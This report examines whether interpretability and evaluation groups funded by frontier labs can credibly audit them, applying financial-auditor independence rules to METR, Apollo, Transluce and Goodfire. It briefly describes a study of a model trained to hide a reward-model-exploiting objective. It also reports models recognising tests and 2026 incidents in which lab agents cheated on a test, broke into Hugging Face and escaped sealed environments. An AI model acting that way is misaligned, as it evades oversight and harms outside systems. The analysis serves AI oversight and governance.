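# Can Interpretability Organizations Funded by AI Labs Audit Those Labs?

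## What an interpretability audit is and what independence means

An interpretability audit examines an AI model, or the company that trained it, using evidence from inside the model as well as what the model writes. This report concerns audits of the *frontier labs*, the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Few organizations outside the labs have the skills for this work, and many of them depend on a lab for investment, contracts, computing power or access to its models. Whether to trust such an organization depends on the job, because a tie to a lab that does no harm in one kind of work can compromise another.

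### Looking inside a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text by doing a very long calculation. Its *weights* are the billions of numbers that determine the calculation. Training adjusts them automatically, so nobody can learn why the model flattered one user and refused another by reading the code. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, not only from its inputs and outputs.

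In a typical study, researchers run text through the model and record its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes. Single activations seldom mean much, because the network spreads each concept over many of them. The researchers therefore train a second, much simpler network, often a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a list of thousands or millions. They label each feature by looking at which texts activate it. One feature may respond to legal language and another to flattery. To test whether a feature affects the model's output, they raise or suppress it while the model runs. The labels are still human guesses, and the features never reproduce the activations completely, so the result is partial evidence about what the model computes.

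An interpretability audit requires *white-box access* to the model's weights and internal activations. Anyone can download an open-weight model and start, but the leading labs keep their best models closed. Customers can only exchange text with these models, and the activations stay on the lab's servers. Only the lab can give an outsider more access, so it controls who audits it.

The case for interpretability audits rests on the weakness of tests that look only at behaviour. WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), an NPR report, quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warning that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that test results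 are hard to generalise to other settings. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its activations might still reveal this, but whether they would do so reliably is an open research question.

### A test with a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, ran the best-known trial of such an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first built a model with a hidden flaw. Labs often train language models against a *reward model*, a program that scores answers in place of human raters, and reward models make mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about such mistakes (for instance, that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate) and then trained it to exploit some of them. They confirmed that it also exploited mistakes that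 had appeared only in the documents. It had developed a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, and its answers did not reveal this when the researchers asked.

Four teams who knew neither the objective nor the training history then looked for anything of concern. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective. They combined sparse autoencoders with searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

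Only one team worked without inside access, and each team was made up of different people, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of that access. The training data also contained documents describing the mistakes the model had learned to exploit, so a good search could take a team most of the way to the answer. If an objective arose by accident, the training data would not contain such documents. The exercise therefore supports inside access in a broad sense, including access to data, better than it supports interpretability methods alone. The teams' answers could also be checked against a known objective, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in a real model has no such way to confirm that nothing was there.

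Every team also wanted to win, and none could lose a contract by announcing the flaw. The exercise therefore measured their ability to find a problem but not their willingness to report one.

### Tool vendor, research partner, evaluator, auditor

Interpretability organizations do several kinds of work for labs, and press releases tend not to distinguish between them. Different people rely on the results of each kind.

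| Role | What the organization provides | Who relies on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool vendor | Software or services for inspecting models | The lab's own engineers, who can drop a tool that does not work |
| Research partner | A joint study or a new method | The partners, and researchers who read the paper and try to reproduce it |
| Evaluator | Test results on a particular question, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack | The lab when it decides on a release, and readers of its safety reports |
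| Auditor | A conclusion on whether the lab meets stated criteria | Regulators, investors, customers and members of the public who cannot check for themselves |

A vendor can want its customer to prosper without harming anyone. But readers rely on an auditor's conclusion because they can't do the inspection themselves, so any reason to doubt the auditor is also a reason to doubt the conclusion. The same organization can hold several of these roles at once. One example is Goodfire, an interpretability company with Anthropic among its investors, which this report discusses in a separate section.

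The distinction between evaluator and auditor causes the most confusion. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a California nonprofit, assessed only whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could accelerate AI research and development. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR explicitly said its summary did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model follows the goals and limits its developers intended. METR's work is a respectable evaluation, but a reader who took it as general assurance that the model is safe would be treating it as an audit.

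The labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, sorts outside assessments differently, by what they do for the developer. In *supplementation*, the outsider adds expertise or staff to the lab's own testing, which is close to research partnership or contracting. In *robustness* work, the outsider tests the model with methods it chooses, as an evaluator does. *Confirmation* is closest to auditing. The outsider re-runs the lab's tests, reviews their design, or checks whether the lab's safety conclusions follow from its evidence. But the Forum describes confirmation partly as a check against the developer's "internal requirements", so a lab that sets weak requirements can pass even an honest audit.

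*Embedded evaluators* are outside examiners who work inside a lab for a period, with access to its internal systems and staff. Their work spans the categories in the table. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) assigns them both to probe models for failures and to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic describes their access as comparable to an employee's. For interpretability work, this leaves open whether they can handle model weights, since a lab need not let every employee do so.

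### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditing has two separate tests of independence. An examiner has *independence in fact* if its ties to the party it examines do not influence its judgment. It has *independence in appearance* if an informed outsider who knew about those ties would still trust its judgment.

Independence in fact is a state of mind, which outsiders cannot observe. Even examiners may misjudge their own independence, since someone who has talked himself out of an awkward finding will usually say, sincerely, that he weighed the evidence. Outsiders can observe ties to the lab, so they judge independence by appearance. Appearance can mislead either way. An evaluator with a large contract may be scrupulous, while one with no declared interest may be hoping for a job at the lab.

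Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture shows that an evaluator can appear less independent without any evidence that its work is biased. Anthropic funds the evaluation directly, and Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies. According to WFAE, the two firms' press releases did not address the possible conflict. On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they said that, at a minimum, evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier labs, do other significant commercial business with them, or receive payment that depends on the findings. Accenture's other work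 for Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the condition on commercial business.

A month later, Anthropic published its own criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It requires expertise and independence, and its independence requirement rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. The researchers' letter covers the reverse case, in which a lab owns the evaluator. This case is more awkward for interpretability start-ups, because a lab may have bought only a small share of one.

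Whether an auditor appears independent also depends on the observer. METR says that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which would satisfy many observers. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported more broadly that Trump administration officials distrusted many safety reviewers over links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. That objection has more to do with reviewers' beliefs than with lab money. If it holds, the expected bias would often run against the labs. The definition of independence in appearance specifies an *informed* outsider because judging independence requires knowing which ties matter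 and in which direction they would bias the auditor.

### What an audit is worth

Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, gave the standard way to put ability and independence together in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). She defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market judges it, that the auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. In symbols:

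audit quality = P(find the problem) × P(report it, once found)

An auditor's chance of finding a breach depends on skill, effort and what the auditor can see. DeAngelo measured an auditor's independence from a client by the chance that the auditor would report a breach after discovering it.

Suppose three imaginary auditors each examine a model that has a serious hidden flaw. The last column gives the chance that a model has such a flaw after the auditor has reported none, assuming that one model in five has one and that no auditor raises a false alarm.

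| Auditor | Finds it | Reports it, once found | Finds and reports it | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box access, paid by the lab | 80% | 60% | 48% | about 12% |
| Text access only, no ties | 30% | 95% | about 29% | about 15% |
| White-box access, no ties | 80% | 95% | 76% | about 6% |

With these numbers, the paid insider is worth more than the independent outsider, which is the best argument for letting lab-funded organizations audit at all. The outsider is worth more if the insider's chance of reporting a finding falls below about 36%. No one has measured these probabilities for AI audits, and an average may overstate the insider's value, because an auditor has the most reason to soften the findings that would damage the lab most.

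Access mainly affects the chance of finding a problem. WFAE reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Because a paid auditor could lose income by reporting a problem, money mainly affects whether it reports what it finds.

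Dependence on a lab for access can also affect what an auditor reports, because even an organization that takes no money from the lab may need access again. METR has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with those companies.

DeAngelo's main argument was that size helps keep an auditor independent, because a firm with many clients would risk its reputation with all of them by hiding a problem for one. Interpretability organizations can hardly get this protection, because there are so few frontier labs to serve. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

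### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached other organizations' systems from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. Outside investigators helped examine both companies' incidents.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow the improvement of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compared this arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes sit alongside a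 bank's employees. The comparison makes the evaluators seem somewhat more independent than they are, because bank supervisors answer to a regulator, while Anthropic invited its evaluators in.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that independent evaluators with such access were a great idea and that "we will do the same", as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported.

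On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

- technical and operational controls on the models inside each company
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who checks the same thing from outside
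- an independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they identify

The "or" in the clause on outsiders gives a company a choice between two rather different jobs. The signatories named no common auditor and no single method of testing, so each company can also choose who does the work. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text leaves room for later legislation, and WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps".

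Practice changed faster than the law. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that legislation on frontier AI should cover both auditing and embedded evaluators.

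## Listing the financial and personal ties

Before anyone can judge how an auditor's ties would look to an informed outsider, someone has to list them. For each tie, the list should give the other party, the amount, the date, and what the organization would lose if it published a finding that hurt the lab. The date and the possible loss can matter more than the amount. A job an examiner left five years ago probably influences her less than a small contract that the lab can renew next month.

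The list should also include the organization's total income. Accountants call a financial interest *material* if it is large enough, relative to its holder, to affect judgment. A $2 million contract would supply 40% of the income of a group with an annual income of $5 million, but only 4% for a group with $50 million. A lab can therefore become an important source of income for a small research group without spending much.

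### How each tie creates dependence

A lab can own shares in an interpretability organization, or the organization can own shares in a lab. A lab that owns shares in an interpretability company, as Anthropic does in Goodfire, profits if the company does well and can decide whether to invest again. An organization that owns shares in a lab loses money if its report lowers the lab's value. Investor announcements are the usual place to look for lab ownership. For example, Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC (2026). Anyone assessing Vals AI would look up who invested and whether those investors also own part of a lab that it tests. A lab cannot own shares in a nonprofit, but a nonprofit can still depend on donations from people who own lab shares.

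The danger with fees lies mostly in the next contract, because the lab has already agreed to pay for the current one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" An auditor can have this worry even if the lab makes no threat. The list should therefore record each lab's share of the organization's income over several years and the date its current contract ends.

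*Compute credits* give an organization free or discounted use of a lab's models or hardware. If the lab withdrew them, an organization that had built its research around them would have to buy the same service with its other income. The credits look like a smaller favour than cash because they cannot pay salaries and probably cost the lab less than the list price.

A useful list also separates credits by how the organization uses them. Labs charge for their models by the *token*, a short piece of text. An evaluator that uses free tokens to test the lab's own model is receiving what it has to examine, much as a financial auditor receives the company's books. If it uses them to write its own software or to study something else, the lab is covering part of its running costs.

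Grants from people who own lab shares are harder to trace, because the lab pays nothing. For example, a foundation might hold shares in a lab and also fund an evaluator. If a damaging report lowered the value of the shares, the foundation would have less to give away. This could bias the evaluator if it expected the foundation to cut its grant, or if it identified with the foundation's interests. Either is possible, but the foundation would notice the loss only if a single report moved the value of a very large company. The tie is usually weaker than a fee of the same size from the lab, but it becomes more serious when one such donor provides most of the evaluator's income.

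Personal ties need their own part of the list. An examiner who holds shares in the lab, often from an earlier job there, has a direct stake in the result, which the organization can address by keeping that person off the audit. Former employment without shares is harder to weigh, because someone who has helped train frontier models knows where to look for hidden problems but may also accept an old colleague's explanation too readily.

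The hope of a very well-paid job at a frontier lab can affect people who have no tie to the lab today. An organization can be in the same position if it hopes a lab will buy it, as OpenAI reportedly considered doing with Goodfire.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, required staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relationships that might overlap with their work and to update it once a year. The list covered family, romantic partners, close friends, anyone who supported the staff member financially, former employers, and professional mentors or mentees. An interpretability organization could ask the same of everyone who works on an audit.

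### Where to find them

The best funding pages give the donor, amount, date and purpose of each donation. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, lists donations of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page. Five entries for Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026 total about $34.6 million, most of it from a single general-support grant of $22.7 million. Another of the five is a $600,000 "compute budget" from July 2026, so readers can see that a foundation, not a lab, paid for that computing.

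US nonprofits also file a public annual tax return, Form 990. It lists the organization's total contributions, the pay of its leading staff, and certain dealings with insiders. A charity can remove donors' names from the public copy, so the return often won't show who gave the money. It may still be possible to identify a donor that is a foundation, because foundations list the grants they make in their own returns. Free use of a lab's models may not appear at all, since the form doesn't count donated services as contributions. The returns also come out late. In October 2026, the most recent filing CNBC had for METR covered 2024.

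A foundation's return can also fail to reveal lab shares. For *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the financial news site Protos examined the latest available filing of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation reported $10.1 billion in assets and named hundreds of public stocks, but not Anthropic. Because it grouped private equity and venture capital under generic headings, the absence of Anthropic's name does not show whether the foundation held shares in the company.

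*System cards*, the safety documents that labs publish with new models, help to establish who has worked for a lab. OpenAI, for example, includes summaries of outside evaluations in its cards. Several years of cards give a rough history of which organizations a lab keeps inviting back. An outside organization may disclose in a footnote to its own report whether the lab paid it. Each report is worth checking for this, because the same organization can work unpaid on one assessment and for a fee on the next.

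An organization may have ties that appear in none of these places. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the nonprofit sorts information, including "lab relationships" and "funding", into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organization. There are ordinary reasons for keeping ties confidential, such as a donor who wants privacy, but a funding page with no troubling names is then weaker evidence of independence than it looks.

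### METR: no cash from labs, but free tokens

METR refuses money from AI labs, which makes it a good case for seeing how an organization can still depend on labs without their funding. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. On its website, METR names many of its supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Security Institute (a British government body) and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Unlike Epoch AI, it does not list amounts. Some supporters are pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which combine gifts from several donors, so the original donors are not listed.

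In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in total contributions that METR reported on its tax return for 2024. METR has evidently grown a great deal, but commitments are promises that may cover several years, while the tax return counts contributions for one year. For example, *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced in October 2024 that about $17 million from that funding initiative would support METR's work. That is more than METR reported from all its donors for the year, so at least part of the grant must have fallen outside the 2024 total.

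Protos doubled the $71 million to get "annualized" commitments of $142 million, which treats one fundraising drive as steady income. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff when CNBC checked. Spending $71 million on them in one year would come to more than $1.4 million each. The money seems more likely to last for years or pay for many more people.

METR has tightened its rule on donations from lab employees. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a forum post that appears to date from 2025, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to such donations if they excluded senior decision-makers at the labs and stayed below half of its funding. Half is a lot for an organization that assesses those employees' companies, and many of them would have been donating wealth that came from lab shares. METR's *Why donate?* states that it now refuses any donation made "by or at the direction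 of" employees of frontier AI companies.

The words "at the direction of" extend the rule to gifts an employee makes through a fund or a relative. The one-sentence rule on the donation page does not mention former employees, although someone who left a lab last year and kept the shares has the same financial interest as a colleague who stayed. METR recommends that most donors give through Every.org, a donation site that passes the money on in batches, which raises the question of how METR checks where those donors work.

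The labs' largest known contribution to METR is free use of their models. METR calls the quantity of free tokens "significant" and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a forum post, quotes an earlier statement from METR that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it compute credits to support evaluation research. Barnes added that several labs gave METR continuing free access for research even when it was not running a particular evaluation. This research access is the part that saves METR money it would otherwise have to spend. Without a dollar value, outsiders cannot tell whether the saving is material. METR could largely settle this by publishing what each lab's tokens would have cost at list price, with separate figures for evaluation and other work.

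METR hires from the same small group of people as the labs. Barnes founded it in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. She has argued that this overlap is hard to avoid. The labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, so METR needs researchers who could otherwise work at a lab. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". That should make lab jobs less tempting, although base salary does not include the shares that a lab can offer.

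### The criticism of METR's ties to Anthropic

Several critics attacked these ties in September 2026, after Amodei named METR as an example of the embedded evaluators he wanted. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no and made three complaints about independence, some much stronger than others.

The simplest complaint is that METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts free tokens, their main product. Gyges estimates the tokens to be worth "millions of dollars" but gives no calculation, and does not accuse METR of reselling them. Still, Gyges is right that a valuable gift from the company under examination belongs on the list, whatever form it takes.

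The complaint about personal ties relies on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges presents this as proof of a close tie to Anthropic, though the passage does not name any lab. A reader would need to know which METR staff have friends or partners at which lab, and whether those staff work on that lab's assessments. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which could establish this without exposing everyone's private life.

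The most complicated complaint concerns donors. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Under its old name, Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR separated in 2023. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this connection, but reports that METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects everyone understood that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about one seventh.

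At about the same time, the writer Kevin Bass made a broader accusation in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares ultimately help fund METR, and called for a congressional investigation. Protos reported the claim but said it had not verified it. According to Protos, Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated that it was at most 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion.

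The strength of the tie depends partly on where in the range the stake falls. If Good Ventures held the stake, $500 million would be about 5% of the assets in its latest filing, while a stake near the upper limit would be one of its most valuable assets. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". That answers the suggestion that he was enriching himself, but a fall in Anthropic's value would still leave his foundation with less to give. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said that the shares had not literally gone to his organization. That is correct, but the donors are still connected to Anthropic.

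METR says that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses any that remain in the relevant reports, as it did with its statement about friendships and shared offices. It has also published criticism of Anthropic. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding is evidence that METR does not exist to give Anthropic clean reports.

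A critical review does not prove that METR has never softened a finding, and rejecting an argument for low risk is easier than telling the public that the risk is high. But the strong version of the accusation, that Anthropic's backers pay for favourable reviews, lacks its most important proof, because nobody has so far shown a donor influencing a result. The weaker version, that METR is closer to Anthropic than a bank supervisor is to a bank, is correct, and METR partly concedes it in its own disclosures.

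### Apollo Research, Transluce and OpenAI's payments

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, takes nearly the opposite view of lab money. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as in older industries, and says that it generally asks the organizations that commission its work to pay the market rate. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. Apart from these fees, it takes no grants or investment from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company.

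A market fee in a written contract is easier to define than a mixture of gifts, credits and goodwill, and it leaves the evaluator less indebted to the lab. But it also makes Apollo's income, unlike METR's, depend on repeat business from a few customers. Apollo's published rules set no limit on how much of its income may come from one lab. Its rule about removing staff covers financial interests, so it would not apply to an evaluator whose partner or closest friend works on the model under review.

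In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it offers all its outside assessors compensation through direct payment, credits that subsidize use of its models, or both. Some assessors decline. OpenAI added that payment never depends on the results of an assessment. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but assessors still have an interest in being invited back.

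Outsiders may have trouble finding out how much OpenAI pays its assessors. OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with them, which it described as illustrative, and one excerpt treats "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential information. An assessor that signed such a contract would generally need OpenAI's consent to reveal its fee.

These terms became more important on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted OpenAI as saying that the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord. The public may therefore treat these organizations as the independent check the accord promised. Press accounts are unclear about the payments. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;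 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes OpenAI's statement that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. A standard would presumably have to specify whether assessors must publish their fees.

METR presumably takes no cash, since it told CNBC that it had accepted no payment from OpenAI for its August report on the Hugging Face attack, and its general policy has not changed. Apollo presumably charges. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. At an assumed $25,000 per person-month, including overheads, the fee would be $600,000, which could be a large or small part of Apollo's income. There is no similar policy from which to guess whether Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems, charges. OpenAI has said that it will supply both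 Apollo and Transluce with the computing they need for their tests. Since they will use it to examine OpenAI's own models and methods, this is closer to access than to payment.

The prospect of further work also ties two of the assessors, Transluce and METR, to OpenAI. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and the two sides intend to follow it with another of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. METR and OpenAI have "preliminarily agreed" on a second METR assessment but have not settled its scope. Both organizations may therefore have to report on OpenAI while they wait for it to confirm their next assessment. This can give OpenAI influence over both organizations even if it keeps its promise that pay never depends on results, and over METR even without a fee.

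The list below draws on these sources. Its right-hand column gives the questions that anyone relying on the organization should still ask.

| Organization | Ties and income on record | Still to ask |
|---|---|---|
| METR, a US nonprofit | $13.6 million in contributions in 2024; about $71 million in commitments announced in August 2026. No cash from AI companies and no donations from frontier-lab employees. "Significant" free tokens. Social ties to lab staff and a shared research centre. | How much each donor gave; what the tokens would cost at list price; whether former lab employees who still hold shares can donate |
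| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees from the organizations it evaluates, but no other grants or investment from them. Six people inside OpenAI for four months from the November 2026 agreement. | Its legal form and owners; its total income and each lab's share; the OpenAI fee; friends and partners of staff at the labs |
| Transluce | Six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests, with computing from OpenAI. A second assessment intended for early 2027. | Its legal form; its donors and the amounts; whether OpenAI pays it; what would stop the second assessment |

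An organization can answer most of these questions in a short letter. A contract may prevent it from disclosing a fee, so the same questions should also go to the lab, which can permit the disclosure. If both refuse, the list should include the refusals and their dates.

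## Testing the ties against the rules for financial auditors

Regulators have spent decades deciding which ties should stop an accountant from auditing a company. Their rules do not bind anyone who examines an AI lab, and some fit this work badly. They are still useful here because they set definite limits, which makes it possible to judge a tie rather than only list it.

### Where the rules come from

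In the United States, the main rule on auditor independence is Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, which covers the auditors of companies that sell shares or bonds to the public. Under its general standard, an auditor is not independent if it cannot exercise "objective and impartial judgment", or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it cannot (Securities and Exchange Commission [SEC], 2021). These conditions concern independence in fact and independence in appearance, respectively.

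The rest of the rule covers particular ties, but a tie it does not mention must still meet the general standard. The SEC looks first at whether the tie creates a mutual or conflicting interest between auditor and client, has the auditor check its own work, makes the auditor act as the client's manager or employee, or makes it the client's advocate. Amendments in 2020 changed several of the detailed provisions. *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), from TXCPA, a society of Texas accountants, notes that the general standard did not change.

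Some of the strictest provisions come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. The act bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and outsourced internal auditing. It also limits the partner who leads an audit to five years in a row, and the SEC's rule then bars that partner from auditing the client for another five. A member of the audit team must generally wait about a year before taking a job overseeing the client's financial reporting, or the firm can no longer audit that client.

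The *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, which many countries use as the basis for their own rules, starts from the ways an auditor's judgment can go wrong. It names five threats, and each has an obvious form in AI work:

- **Self-interest:** the auditor gains if the client does well, as when it hopes for another contract.
- **Self-review:** the auditor judges its own earlier work, such as a monitoring tool that it built for the lab.
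- **Advocacy:** the auditor promotes the client, for instance by selling the lab's models to other companies.
- **Familiarity:** the auditor is too close to the client's people to doubt them.
- **Intimidation:** the auditor fears the client, perhaps because the client can replace it.

An auditor that finds a serious threat must remove the cause, apply a safeguard that reduces the threat to an acceptable level, or turn down the work. The European Union's audit regulation also limits fees and how long one firm can keep a client.

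### When the client owns part of its auditor

Comparisons between AI evaluators and accountants usually start with an auditor that owns shares in its client. Rule 2-01 forbids the firm and anyone working on the audit from holding any direct investment in the client, however small. But the labs have far more money than the interpretability start-ups, so the lab tends to invest in the auditor instead.

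A separate provision of the rule covers a client's investment in its auditor. An auditor is not independent if the client "has, or has agreed to acquire, any direct investment in the accounting firm", including stocks, bonds, notes and options. The provision sets no minimum size, so even a 1% stake disqualifies the auditor, whether or not the sum is material. Personal holdings of the client's officers and directors count only above 5% of the auditor's shares.

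The wording suits start-ups because it covers convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares and which young companies often use to raise money. A note counts from the day the client holds it, and an agreement to invest counts before any money moves. Mere talks about a purchase, such as OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire, would not fall under this provision, though they could still fail the general standard.

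The rule also lets an auditor resolve some holdings in its client by selling them. The auditor has up to 30 days to sell shares that it inherits or receives as an unsolicited gift, and it can often sell other shares before it takes on a new client. These exceptions do not cover the client's holdings in the auditor, so the lab would have to sell its stake before the period under audit began.

An absolute ban can give odd results. A lab that owns 1% of a start-up alongside twenty other investors may have less influence over it than a lab that pays 40% of its income, but the rule forbids the first arrangement and sets no limit on the second. The argument for the ban is that outsiders can find out whether a lab owns shares more easily than they can find out what it said to the founders about the next funding round. Under this rule, Anthropic's investment would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic,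 whatever the size of the stake.

The rule also treats a company with significant influence over the client as part of the client, unless the client is too small to be material to that company. Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, could fall into this category, so an OpenAI auditor might have to refuse investment from Microsoft too. A competitor of the audited lab would not count as part of the client, so an auditor partly owned by a competitor would only have to meet the general standard.

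The rule applies even less directly to donors. Its definition of an accounting firm includes the firm's parent organizations, so a foundation that controlled an evaluator and owned lab shares would probably disqualify it. But the rule has no equivalent for a foundation that only makes grants. A critic who thinks Moskovitz's Anthropic shares compromise METR therefore has to argue from the general standard and show that an informed outsider would find the connection strong enough to matter.

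### Fees and other services

Nearly every company pays its own auditor, so a fee from the lab does not break the rules for financial auditors. But Rule 2-01 bans *contingent fees*, which depend on what the auditor finds. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), the researchers' letter of 18 September, calls for the same ban, and Apollo and OpenAI already say they follow one.

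Rule 2-01 sets no threshold for how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, but the international code does. If a listed company, or another client of similar public importance, supplies more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must tell the people who govern the client. It must also consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it issues its opinion. After five such years, it must normally resign. For other clients, the threshold is 30% over five years. EU law also uses 15%, but over three years, after which the client's audit committee can let the auditor stay for at most two more.

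An organization funded only by lab fees would struggle to meet the 15% limit. If it worked for all six companies that signed the White House Accord and each paid the same amount, each would supply 16.7% of its income. It would need a seventh client of the same size or money from another source. The $600,000 fee assumed earlier would exceed 15% of Apollo's total income if that income were below $4 million. The 30% limit is easier to meet, since four equal clients would be enough, but it seems too lenient for an auditor whose conclusions the public relies on.

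The code allows a firm to continue as auditor for several years after it crosses the threshold, with outside review. An interpretability organization could use that time to find other income. The reviewer would need to understand the methods and have no stake in the lab.

Other work for the lab can compromise an auditor's independence more than the audit fee does. Rule 2-01 lists ten kinds of service that an auditor may not sell to its client. It allows several of them, including the design of information systems, if the auditor will not have to check the results. The same test works well for interpretability. A company that sold a lab a tool for monitoring training runs, and then audited whether the lab monitored its training properly, would be reviewing its own product. Selling the lab a tool for an unrelated purpose would not create this conflict.

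EU law also limits what an auditor may earn from selling a client permitted non-audit services to 70% of its average annual audit fees from that client over the previous three years. A company that averaged $500,000 a year from auditing a lab could sell that lab up to $350,000 of other services. A start-up whose main business is selling software to labs would exceed that limit almost immediately.

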